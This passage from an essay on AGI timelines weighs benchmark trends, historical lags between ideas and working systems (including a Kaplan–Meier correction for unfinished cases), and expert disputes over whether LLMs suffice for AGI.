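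Growth in the horizon is also hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, so the shape of a curve can't show whether progress is speeding up.

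The pace since 2024 may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the 2026 figures, puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning will by then take up a sizeable share of the compute budget. A laboratory that uses 1 per cent of its compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold without a bigger budget, but one that already uses half can only double it.

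Results on real work are lower. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often the company's coding agents (LLMs that can run programs and act on the results) complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work, at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

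These are the company's own estimates, and its researchers may have handed over different tasks as the agents improved. The rise is still large. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same data to argue that benchmarks are misleading. He finds that the horizon at 80 per cent reliability is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after allowing for unclear or impossible tasks, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's human times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist in the relevant code can be up to ten times faster. Naam attributes the remaining factor of three or four to the messiness of real work.

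Judgment seems to be a separate weakness. METR published results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, while their coding kept improving. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, which could explain the difference.

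OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows the same unevenness. In a late-November review, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi reports that it solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. According to the Russian news story *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the key ideas behind the model, although one said that an agent had suggested important ones.

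An AGI would have to pass these tests easily, so no current system qualifies. The measurements are less useful for estimating how far away AGI is, because most come from software and AI research.

### How far the five years apply to AGI

Researchers spent little of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT waiting for ideas. The 2017 transformer was already close to the form used in later language models, and within a year OpenAI had trained one to predict the next word.

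Developers spent little of this time waiting for cheaper hardware either, because they bought more of it. If the price of computing falls tenfold every five years, it fell about fourfold between the transformer and GPT-3. The rest of the 14,000-fold increase in compute, a factor of about 3,400, had to come mainly from higher spending. Outsiders estimated that GPT-3 cost around 5 million dollars to train. A training run costing 3,400 times as much would cost 17 billion dollars, which the largest companies could perhaps afford. Another increase of that size would bring the cost to 58 trillion dollars, roughly half of what the world economy produces in a year. Developers can't repeat such an increase many times, so a forecaster who expects AGI to come from more scaling should lengthen the interval.

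Developers of a new method would start with small experiments, as the transformer's did, but the chips, data centres, software and money for large ones already exist. This is the strongest reason for using a short interval as the precedent. A cluster of 10,000 modern AI chips, each doing 400 trillion operations a second, could repeat GPT-3's training in under a day. Many of these resources were missing in 2018. PyTorch, now a standard tool for building neural networks, reached version 1.0 only that October.

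However, LLMs had a ready store of human text to learn from. Reading GPT-3's training text would take a person about 5,000 years at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day. People had written all of it for other purposes, and it covers most subjects that people know anything about. A method that learns mainly from its own actions, as a brain does, may have to collect its experience first. One reader of *Foom and doom 1*, a post by Byrnes, doubts that this is a serious obstacle, because developers could modify a brain-like method to imitate human writing too, using perhaps 10²⁶ FLOP, about 300 times the compute of GPT-3. Whether this would work depends on a method that nobody has described, so it is safer to give the five years less weight when estimating how long a method that can't obviously learn from text will take.

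The transformer also came after decades of work on neural networks for reading and translating text, and its inventors could take most of its components from that work. A new method that uses the same components could be developed just as quickly. If it needs a different kind of training, its developers would first have to find their own equivalents of dropout and attention.

Many more people work on AI now than in 2017, and AI systems help them. METR studied this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* However, benchmark scores were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR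 attributes most of the speed-up to AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending explains much of the speed-up. Even if METR is right, a large gain in each person's output has produced a much smaller gain in the speed of progress.

Five years from the transformer to ChatGPT is too short an estimate, partly because ChatGPT in 2022 was useful but often got simple things wrong. It is also too short because the transformer was chosen as an example after it had succeeded. A month before the transformer, a group at Facebook published ConvS2S, a translation network that also read whole sentences in parallel. It scored 25.2 on the test where the transformer scored 28.4. Later in 2017, Hinton published capsule networks, which he hoped would improve on convolution. Neither has led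 to anything like ChatGPT. Counting both as unfinished cases of nine years each raises the median for this small group of 2017 ideas from five years to at least nine.

Byrnes uses the recent history of AI more modestly, to argue that brain-like AGI could arrive in the 2030s, perhaps as early as 2030. Speaking in 2025, he pointed out that deep learning had been a backwater thirteen years earlier and that LLMs had not existed seven years earlier. He asked which method, obscure or unknown today, might attract billions of dollars within five or ten years. The history shows that a method can become dominant that quickly, but not how likely any particular method is to do so. Capsule networks were also new in 2017 and never became dominant. The transformer is a weaker example of an obscure method's rise than AlexNet, since it came from a large company in a field where attention mechanisms were already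 popular. A brain-like method that starts with a few people outside the big laboratories would first have to win those laboratories over, and the five-year figure doesn't include the time that would take.

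## Larger collections of past intervals, and the cases they leave out

The three standard intervals, 5, 42 and 73 years, average 40 years. Without the longest, the average drops to 23.5, and without the shortest, it rises to 57.5. Three cases are too few to show what is typical, and several people have put together larger collections, some from AI and some from technology in general.

### Six AI advances and the ages of their parts

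The fourteen-year age for Deep Blue's search algorithm comes from an essay that the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross wrote for Edge. The essay covers six of the most publicised AI advances of the previous thirty years and gives the age of the key algorithm and the key dataset at the time of each advance.

| Advance | Year | Key algorithm | Age | Key dataset | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level recognition of spontaneous speech | 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts | 3 |
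| Deep Blue beats Kasparov | 1997 | NegaScout | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google translates Arabic and Chinese into English | 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens from web and news pages | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents, mainly reference works and books | 1 |
| Google's GoogLeNet comes close to people at classifying objects | 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
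| DeepMind's program matches people on 29 Atari games | 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | Over fifty Atari games | 2 |

A hidden Markov model treats speech as produced by a chain of hidden steps, such as the parts of a word, and finds the chain most likely to have produced the sound. A mixture of experts combines several models and gives the most weight to those that suit the question. Q-learning uses trial and error to estimate how much reward each action will bring.

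On average, the algorithms were 18 years old and the datasets less than three. Wissner-Gross suggests that a lack of suitable data may have limited progress. On his account, the algorithms for many breakthroughs are already published but don't lead to one until somebody assembles the right dataset. He thinks prioritizing datasets might make breakthroughs come ten times faster.

The ages alone can't establish this. Bread is made from a recipe thousands of years old and flour a few weeks old, but a shortage of flour did not hold bread back for thousands of years. Similarly, data is usually the youngest part of an AI system because a team tends to collect it after deciding what to build. Google, for example, gathered the text for its translation program in the same year that the program succeeded.

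Wissner-Gross also leaves out the age of the hardware. IBM gave Deep Blue new chess chips after it lost its first match against Kasparov in 1996, so in 1997 the chips were about a year old, while the collection of games was six years old. By his reasoning, the chips would have been the limiting factor in chess. The two-year figure for Atari is the age of the software that let researchers run the games easily, though the games themselves came out decades earlier.

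Other estimates attribute less of AI's progress to data. *AI Progress = Leaderboards + Compute + Data + Algorithms* quotes Michael Witbrock, a manager at IBM Research, who attributes about two-thirds of a decade's progress to processing power, 20 per cent to bigger datasets and 10 per cent to better algorithms. This is one person's impression, but Erdil and Besiroglu also found, using measurements on ImageNet, that data contributed less than compute.

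The dates in the table can also be disputed. Leonard Baum and a colleague published the mathematics of hidden Markov models in 1966, Fukushima introduced the convolutional layout in 1979, and alpha–beta appeared in 1958. Using these starting years, the intervals for the three algorithms become 28, 35 and 39 years, and the average for all six rises from 18 to 27 years.

The end date for speech is doubtful as well. Microsoft did not claim to match professional transcribers of telephone conversations until 2016, with a system trained partly on recordings from the early 1990s. If that was the real success, it came more than twenty years after those recordings were made.

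A better test would list every large dataset by year of release and measure how soon an advance followed. ImageNet would have a short interval, since AlexNet came three years later. But the list would also include datasets that led to nothing famous, which Wissner-Gross's method of choosing cases excludes.

### Advances since 2016

Two later successes help check his averages. AlphaFold is DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In a blind test in 2020, its second version had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and experts regard about 90 as comparable with laboratory measurement. Its network relies heavily on attention, so the transformer, then three years old, is a reasonable choice of key algorithm. The key dataset is the Protein Data Bank, where biologists had been depositing structures for 49 years, since 1971.

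The other case is image generation by diffusion. During training, developers add random noise to a picture in small steps, and the network learns to remove it. The network can then turn pure noise into a new picture. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and his colleagues published the method in 2015. If a working system means a publicly available program that draws convincing pictures of almost anything from a written description, Stable Diffusion qualified seven years later, in 2022. It was trained on a collection of captioned pictures released that same year.

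Adding these two cases lowers the average age of the algorithms from 18 to 15 years and raises that of the datasets from under three to eight. The rise comes entirely from the Protein Data Bank. Biologists keep adding to it, so it would also be fair to date it by its latest update, which would lower the datasets' average to two years. Wissner-Gross uses both rules, dating Watson's documents by their last update and ImageNet by its first release.

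The apparent speed-up in turning AI ideas into working systems, suggested by ages of three and seven years, depends on how far back one traces the method. Wissner-Gross usually uses the date of an old algorithm of which the winning system was a variant. By that standard, AlphaFold goes back to 1994, when biologists proposed that two positions in a protein that tend to mutate together probably touch each other. Diffusion goes back at least to 2005, when a statistical technique called score matching appeared. These dates give ages of 26 and 17 years and an overall average of 19.

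Wissner-Gross also forecast in 2016 that machines might complete standardised human examinations within a few years, if someone trained existing algorithms on the right datasets using existing hardware. The timing was good. In a contest that year, the best program correctly answered 59 per cent of the questions on an eighth-grade science exam. By 2019 Aristo, a program from the Allen Institute for AI, scored over 90 per cent on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in New York's eighth-grade science exam. In 2023 OpenAI estimated that its GPT-4 had scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, though a later analysis estimated a lower ranking.

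He was less accurate about how it would be done. Aristo's biggest gains came from transformers, which did not exist when he wrote, and GPT-4 is a transformer too. Both learned mostly from general text, although Aristo also practised on exam questions. GPT-4 used far more compute than any laboratory used in 2016. Recurrent networks with attention did exist then, and one might have passed the same exams with enough text and a big enough computer, but nobody had such a computer. A forecaster who trusted the argument would have got the date right partly by luck.

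### Counting insights instead of years

Wissner-Gross measured how long ideas take to lead to working systems, while the Median Group, a small research group, looked in 2018 at how often important ideas appear. A reply in the forum thread *What were the biggest discoveries innovations in AI and ML* describes the group's list as an attempt to cover every conceptual breakthrough in AI above a certain significance. The person who started the thread wanted a list compiled independently, which helps guard against choosing entries to fit a theory.

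Epoch AI describes the model in a review of AGI forecasts. The modellers counted the discoveries they judged at least as significant as the LSTM, a recurrent network design from 1997, and fitted a straight line to how many had been made since 1945. A user then estimates what fraction of the insights needed for AGI people have already found, and the model extends the line to the date when the rest would be found.

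If the line starts at zero in 1945, insights had been accumulating for 73 years by 2018. A user who thinks these insights are 80 per cent of the total gets 73 / 0.8, or about 91 years from 1945, which is 2036. At 50 per cent the answer is 2091, and at 10 per cent it is 2675.

Users who don't want to name a fraction can use a Pareto distribution, which allows for a small chance that AGI needs enormously more insights than anyone has found. If *n* is the number of insights so far, the probability that AGI needs more than *x* of them is (*n* / *x*)^α, where a smaller α means more pessimism. Epoch AI reports a 4 per cent chance of AGI by 2030, 8 per cent by 2050 and 15 per cent by 2100, with a median later than the year 3000. A simplified version of the model with α = 0.23 comes close to all of these. For 2050 the calculation is

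1 − (73 / 105)^0.23 = 0.08,

because 105 years of insights will have accumulated by then.

With the same α, the probability that AGI needs more than ten times as many insights as people had found by 2018 is 10^−0.23, or 59 per cent. The late dates come from this assumption. The historical list gives only the rate at which insights arrive, and doubling that rate would still put the median more than 700 years away.

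The straight line is also questionable because, as Epoch AI points out, it could be too optimistic if researchers have already made the easiest discoveries, or too pessimistic if more money and people speed up the search. The importance of an idea also often becomes clear only years later, as with backpropagation, so any list will have too few recent entries. When Epoch AI's staff divided their trust among five models, they gave this model 3 per cent on average and Davidson's 28 per cent.

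The model predicts only when people will have found the last necessary insight, so a user who accepts its answer should add development time.

### Powered flight and the first reactor

Flight and nuclear energy are two popular comparisons from outside AI, and both have well-documented dates. In 1809 George Cayley began publishing "On Aerial Navigation", which described a flying machine with fixed wings to hold it up and a separate source of power to push it forward. The Wright brothers flew a machine of this kind 94 years later, on 17 December 1903.

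Cayley knew he needed a much lighter engine than any available. The four-stroke petrol engine descends from Nikolaus Otto's engine of 1876, 27 years before the Wrights' flight in 1903. The Wrights also needed a way to keep the machine level, and in 1899 they thought of twisting the wings. Counting from the last key idea, as for chess, gives an interval of four years.

Money made little difference to who built the first working aeroplane. The astronomer Samuel Langley had a $50,000 government grant, but his aeroplane fell into the Potomac nine days before the Wright brothers succeeded with their own savings. A better-funded field therefore doesn't always move faster. However, AI laboratories spend most of their money on compute, which does improve their systems.

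The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. If a neutron could make an atom release two more neutrons, those could do the same to other atoms, and the reaction would sustain itself. Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942, nine years later. For the first five years, Szilard didn't know of an element that would work. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in December 1938 that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them, and the reactor started just under four years later.

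Szilard's idea has no useful publication date, because he had the British Admiralty keep his patent secret. *How Is Science Done?* uses a different starting point, dating the conception of nuclear energy to 1919 and its realisation to 1945, which gives 26 years.

The reactor is the best precedent for people who expect AGI soon after the last idea. A wartime government paid for it, and many of the best physicists worked on it. Fermi's team could also build small trial piles, measure how many neutrons each generation produced, and calculate how big a working reactor had to be. AI developers can predict how well a larger model will predict text, but they can't calculate the size at which a model becomes an AGI.

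### Studies of many innovations

Economists and energy researchers have measured these intervals for larger sets of innovations. In *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, the economist John Enos (1962) listed 35 products and processes, from the spinning jenny to streptomycin. The average time from the earliest conception of each one, in roughly its commercial form, to its first commercial use or sale was 13.6 years.

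The median of Enos's intervals is eight years, but three slow cases pull the average up: the fluorescent lamp took 79 years, the gyro-compass 56 and the cotton picker 53. Together they account for 39 per cent of the years in his table. At the other end, Freon refrigerants took one year. The spread of the intervals is larger than their average, so a forecaster who uses a single typical figure ignores most of the information in the list.

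*How Is Science Done?* has a table of how long 18 ideas took to go from conception to technological realisation. The average is 19 years and the median is about 16. Medical X-rays took about a month, and photography took 56 years.

Five inventions appear in both tables, so they show how much the dating matters. Enos and *How Is Science Done?* respectively give 13 and 32 years for radar, 11 and 12 for nylon, 6 and 16 for the self-winding watch, 13 and 15 for photocopying, and 27 and 30 for the zipper. The five intervals average 14 years in Enos and 21 in *How Is Science Done?*

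Enos also studied the cracking of petroleum, which splits heavy oil into petrol. Eleven inventions behind nine commercial processes had a median interval of 11 years. One of them, the fluidised bed, took 13 years from a patent application in 1929 to the first plant in 1942, but companies did most of the development work in the last five years. By then the French inventor Eugène Houdry had a rival process that was clearly useful, and a group of oil companies set out to get round his patents. A long interval can therefore include a short burst of work that starts once someone else has shown it can be done. Other companies similarly rushed to build their own chatbots after ChatGPT.

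In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) timed thirteen technologies, including cars, cash machines, LED lights and solar panels. They measured from the first laboratory test of a prototype to widespread use, defined as 20 per cent of the highest number ever in use. The median was 32 years. Flat-screen televisions were quickest at 20 years, and cars took 69. The four ways of generating electricity had a median of 43 years, compared with 27 for the nine other products.

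Gross and colleagues also split each interval at the point where the product went on sale. The median was 18 years from prototype to market and also 18 years from market to widespread use. (These don't add up to the 32-year median for the whole interval because medians of parts need not sum to the median of the whole.) Compact fluorescent bulbs took five years to reach the market, and solar panels took 37. Even the solar panel count starts only in 1954, with a silicon cell at Bell Laboratories, although scientists had known since the late 1870s that light could produce electricity in selenium.

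| Study | Cases | Start | End | Typical interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enos | 35 products and processes | Conception in nearly commercial form | First commercial use | Mean 13.6, median 8 |
| Enos | 11 oil-cracking inventions | First statement of the general idea | First commercial plant | Median 11 |
| *How Is Science Done?* | 18 ideas | Conception | Technological realisation | Mean 19, median about 16 |
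| Gross and colleagues | 13 technologies | Prototype in the laboratory | On sale | Median 18 |
| Gross and colleagues | The same 13 | Prototype in the laboratory | Widespread use | Median 32 |

For AGI, the intervals that end with a first sale are more useful than those that end with widespread use. Spreading cars or power stations across a country means replacing expensive things that still work, which doesn't have to happen before AGI exists. But a first sale sets a lower standard than AGI does, because early televisions and zippers sold despite obvious faults, and a system with obvious faults in its thinking wouldn't count as AGI.

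Enos noticed two patterns that bear on AI. The interval seemed shorter when the inventor also tried to bring the product to market, as AI laboratories do, but longer for electronic innovations than for mechanical or chemical ones. Neither pattern is very secure, because the sample was 35 cases from several centuries.

Axios' *The long road to clean energy innovation* (2020) gives a much wider range, from 18 to more than 100 years between a first prototype and a 1 per cent market share. These figures are the International Energy Agency's projections for new technologies such as long-haul electric lorries, so they don't belong in a table of past cases.

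### What happens when only successes count

Gross and colleagues left out technologies that had failed, partly because good data were easier to find for technologies in use. Enos chose his oil processes because they had been very successful. Lists like these can't show how likely an idea is to succeed, and they make success look faster than it is.

Suppose half of all good ideas take 10 years to become working systems and the other half take 50. In 2026, a historian looks at 100 good ideas from 1990. Fifty have succeeded, each after 10 years, so the historian calculates an average of 10 years. The true average is 30. The historian has the right interval for each of the fifty, but the average leaves out the slower ideas, which won't become working systems until 2040.

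Some ideas are never put into use. Enos remarks in a footnote that an innovation needs several steps to succeed in turn, such as finding money, hiring workers and opening a market, and that a single failure prevents it. If there are five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, only 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, of inventions succeed, and the other two-thirds would be missing from a table like his.

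### Eight cases, three of them unfinished

Statisticians who study survival after medical treatment have the same problem, since some patients are still alive when the study ends. In 1958 Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a way to include these patients without assuming when they will die. The method works equally well for ideas that have not yet led to a working system.

The example uses five finished cases and three that are still open in 2026. In 1951 the American physicist Lyman Spitzer proposed a device to hold a very hot gas in a magnetic field so that its atoms would fuse and release energy, but no fusion plant has yet supplied electricity to a grid. Peter Shor showed in 1994 how a quantum computer could factor large numbers, but nobody has built one that can factor the numbers used in encryption. Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give a computer common sense through millions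 of hand-written facts and rules, but it has never matched an ordinary person's.

| Idea and the bar it has to meet | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion: a public picture generator | 2015 | 2022 | 7 |
| Chain reaction: a working reactor | 1933 | 1942 | 9 |
| Backpropagation in neural networks: AlexNet's win | 1986 | 2012 | 26 |
| Quantum factoring: numbers used in encryption | 1994 | – | more than 32 |
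| Alpha–beta: victory over the chess champion | 1958 | 1997 | 39 |
| Hand-written rules: human-level common sense | 1984 | – | more than 42 |
| Magnetic fusion: electricity for a grid | 1951 | – | more than 75 |
| Fixed wings with separate power: powered flight | 1809 | 1903 | 94 |

The five finished cases average 35 years. Adding the three unfinished ones (fusion, quantum factoring and Cyc) at their present ages raises the average to 40.5. This is still too low, because it counts all three as if they had succeeded this year.

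A Kaplan–Meier estimate goes through the successes in order of length. At each one, it calculates what fraction of the cases unfinished just before that point remained unfinished after it. Multiplying the fractions up to a given number of years gives the share of ideas still unfinished after that long. An idea that still has no working system is counted up to its present age and then drops out.

All eight cases were still waiting just before year 7, when diffusion succeeded and left 7/8 of them waiting. The reactor's success at year 9 left 6/7 of the remaining seven. Multiplying 7/8 by 6/7 gives 75 per cent, the share still waiting after year 9. AlexNet's success at year 26 left 5/6 of the remaining six.

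The correction begins to matter at the next step, year 39. Quantum factoring is still unfinished after 32 years, so nobody knows whether it will take longer than 39, and it drops out. That leaves four cases just before year 39, and the chess victory removes one of them. Cyc drops out at 42 and fusion at 75, leaving only flight.

| Years after the idea | Waiting just before | Fraction still waiting | Share of all ideas still unfinished |
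|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 7/8 | 87.5% |
| 9 | 7 | 6/7 | 75% |
| 26 | 6 | 5/6 | 62.5% |
| 39 | 4 | 3/4 | 47% |
| 94 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The median is the first point at which the share drops below half, here 39 years. The median of the finished cases alone is 26. To get an average, we multiply the length of each stretch by the share still unfinished during it:

7 × 1 + 2 × 0.875 + 17 × 0.75 + 13 × 0.625 + 55 × 0.469 = 55 years.

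The corrected average is therefore 20 years longer than the plain one. The correction also lowers the estimated chance that an idea becomes a working system within ten years, from 40 per cent (two of the five finished cases) to 25 per cent (the Kaplan–Meier estimate).

With so few cases, one doubtful date can change the result more than the correction does. Dating the start of flight to 1889, when the German engineer Otto Lilienthal published his book on bird flight and aviation, instead of 1809 shortens its interval to 14 years and lowers the plain average from 35 years to 19. The share of cases still unfinished then stays at 33 per cent after year 39, because no case finishes later. The method therefore gives no average, which probably reflects the data better.

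### Abandoned and forgotten ideas

The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that a case that drops out has the same prospects as the others of its age. That is reasonable for fusion, which thousands of people still work on, but much less so for Cyc, because most of the field gave up on hand-written common sense long ago. If we decide that Cyc will never succeed, it should stay among the waiting cases permanently. Flight and Cyc are then both waiting just before year 94, and when flight succeeds, the share still unfinished falls to 23 per cent instead of zero.

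Forgotten ideas are harder to deal with because they aren't in the table. People remember an idea because it worked or because someone is still trying to make it work. In 1975 nobody listing promising ideas in AI would have mentioned Linnainmaa's thesis on rounding errors, and it appears in histories now only because backpropagation succeeded. Many similar theses may have led nowhere.

Even a few forgotten ideas would change the result. If we add four hypothetical ideas from 1976 that nobody has built or remembers, the number of cases rises to twelve, the share still unfinished after 39 years rises from 47 to 66 per cent, and the median rises from 39 years to 94. No statistical method can correct for this unless we know how many forgotten ideas there are and how old they are.

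The blog (Roughly) Daily quotes a study of a related gap, between the year when people could first have made an invention and the year when they did. For more than half of the inventions, the average estimate of when the invention first became straightforward to make was within 10 years of the actual date. But for 30 inventions, or 18 per cent, the average gap between the earliest plausible date and the actual one was over a century, and for eight it was over a thousand years. This study also covers only successes, so it leaves out any invention that has been possible for centuries but that nobody has thought of yet.

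One way to reduce the problem is to choose cases from a source written before the outcomes were known. For example, someone could take every method in the proceedings of the first NeurIPS conference, a meeting on neural networks held in 1987, and follow each one to the present. Most would probably be dead ends, and deciding which methods were serious candidates for a working system would take a lot of judgment. Wissner-Gross, Enos, and Gross and colleagues did not choose their cases this way.

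How much the missing failures matter depends on the question. A forecaster estimating how long AGI will take if its key idea is sound can leave out ideas that could never have worked, but needs to include those that are slow to work. A forecaster estimating whether a particular new idea will lead to AGI at all needs to include both. In practice the two kinds are hard to tell apart, because a sound idea can go many decades without producing a working system.

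## Judging whether the key idea for AGI is already known

To forecast AGI by adding a past interval to a start date, a forecaster first has to decide whether anybody has published the last key idea, because the interval starts when that idea is published. If somebody has, the large laboratories may already be scaling it up, or it may be in a paper that few people believe in or can afford to test.

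| State of the last key idea | Closest precedent | Start of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Published, and large laboratories are scaling it | Transformer, 2017 onwards | 2017, or the year of a later addition |
| Published, but neglected or short of resources | Backpropagation to AlexNet, 1970 to 2012 | The year of publication |
| Not yet found | First neural-network model to AlphaGo, 1943 to 2016, or none | An unknown future year |

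Suppose a forecaster expects AGI to arrive 26 years after its key idea, because that was the time from the 1986 backpropagation article to AlexNet. If the key idea is the transformer, published in 2017, the forecast is 2043. If it is the design that Yann LeCun published in 2022 and now favours, the forecast is 2048. If somebody finds the key idea in 2035, the forecast is 2061.

The 1943 precedent is only a loose match for a case where the key idea is still undiscovered, because McCulloch and Pitts had at least published a first sketch of theirs. If AGI doesn't yet have even a sketch of its key idea, none of the three standard intervals measures how long AGI will take.

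### The case that LLMs are enough

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is a leading advocate of the view that present methods, with modest additions, will lead to AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call people with this view scaling maximalists, who expect AGI between the late 2020s and early 2030s.

People who think the key idea is already known rely mainly on the scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as compute and data grow. If each doubling of compute cut the error by 5 per cent, ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, would leave 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, of the original error. Laws of this form have held over several orders of magnitude, and these people see no principled reason for them to fail at any particular size. The models also became competent at coding,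 mathematics and medicine, which suggests that they are learning something general.

But the laws predict errors on text, and nobody knows how small the error must get before a model can do nearly all intellectual work. As Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 1*, recurrent networks also follow scaling laws, but their curve differs from the transformer's. An undiscovered method could have a much better one.

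The laboratories may also run out of training text. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of good public writing sometime between 2026 and 2032. It is an open question whether text written by the models could replace it.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei predicted that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and do Nobel-level research in several fields within two (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). The forecast about developers looks very unlikely, since OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of research tasks lasting two to four hours. But missing the date by a few years wouldn't show that the method is wrong.

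Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the same meeting that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs. He listed gaps in learning from a few examples, continuous learning, long-term memory, reasoning and planning. He still put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50 per cent, using a definition that requires the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. A forecaster can therefore believe that an idea is missing and still expect AGI fairly soon.

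### What the critics think is missing

LeCun thinks LLMs lack a world model, which predicts what will happen after a given action. A robot with a world model could predict that a glass will fall if pushed over the edge of a table, and so put it down in the middle. LeCun argues that LLMs have succeeded "because language is easy". He thinks they don't deal with the real world, and that this is why nobody has a household robot yet. According to Brown University's (2026) account of a lecture he gave in April, he sees LLMs as essentially a dead end.

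His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, a deep learning method that learns mainly from video. A program that predicts video pixel by pixel has to predict every reflection on the falling glass. LeCun's method predicts a more abstract description, such as that the glass is on the floor.

LeCun's idea is published and outside the mainstream, but it is no longer short of money. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion, enough for 200 training runs at GPT-3's estimated cost of $5 million. He had nothing like this funding in the 1990s, so a forecaster who thinks his idea is the key one should subtract from the 1970–2012 interval most of the time spent waiting for cheaper computers. In 2024 LeCun expected human-level AI to take several years if not a decade, and possibly much longer.

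In a chapter on robots and other systems that act in the world, a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) argues that a system can't learn how to act by passively watching. LeCun's method of learning from video would therefore also need experience of what its own actions do, and the web doesn't have millions of hours of that.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else, such as symbolic methods, which use explicit facts and rules. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), he and Ernest Davis argued in 2019 that recognising statistical patterns is not enough to cope reliably with new combinations of familiar parts, an ability called compositional generalisation. For example, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers perfectly but usually got five-digit sums wrong, whereas a child who has learned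 to carry digits can add numbers of any length.

Defenders of LLMs reply that newer models write out the steps or run a program to do the sum. But running a program is a symbolic method, so Marcus can cite this as support for his view. If AGI turns out to be an LLM that uses ordinary software, the two sides may never agree on whether it needed a new idea.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects to imitation as a way of learning. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that LLMs learn what a person would say, while animals learn from what happens when they act. He thinks an intelligent system needs goals and has to learn from experience throughout its life. Developers train LLMs with reinforcement learning after training them on text, which answers part of his objection, but the reinforcement learning usually ends before anyone starts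 using the model.

Byrnes expects AGI to use a method closer to the learning algorithm of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and he thinks the whole of it runs more or less one algorithm, which can learn language, science or how to run a company. He doubts that LLMs will ever found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, but some algorithm can, because people have done it.

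The brain proves that such an algorithm exists, but researchers could still be far from finding it. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex, and none has led to a useful program. The brain's example also doesn't establish the claim that LLMs can't do the same work in another way. Byrnes doesn't argue for that claim in the post, and he expects events to settle it quite soon.

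*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* makes the stronger claim that LLMs have made no progress on hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation or reliability. This is hard to believe, because the length of software tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate has grown from seconds to hours.

### Learning after training ends

Hassabis, Sutton and Byrnes all mention continual learning, which means permanently acquiring knowledge and skills from experience. Developers normally fix an LLM's weights before releasing it. After that, the model can use the information in its context window, the text it can process at once, but loses it when the text is gone.

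Patel argued in June 2025 that this was a major obstacle to AGI that nobody would overcome within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, one of the builders of AlexNet, later agreed that it was a major obstacle. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Amodei replied that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The prediction has a clear date, but people can disagree about what counts as satisfying.

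One proposal is to make the context window longer. A person who takes in 150 words a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, takes in 360 million words in 20 years. A window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, so the person takes in 480 times as much as would fit. A database that the model can search would solve the size problem.

Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that this misses the point, because a larger memory stores information, while a person who spends 20 years in a career also acquires new ways of thinking. He imagines sealing a group of human geniuses in a data centre for a century, and expects that they would produce whole new sciences. LLMs with fixed weights in the same position would have to keep any new science in their context windows, and he doubts they could understand it well enough to build on it.

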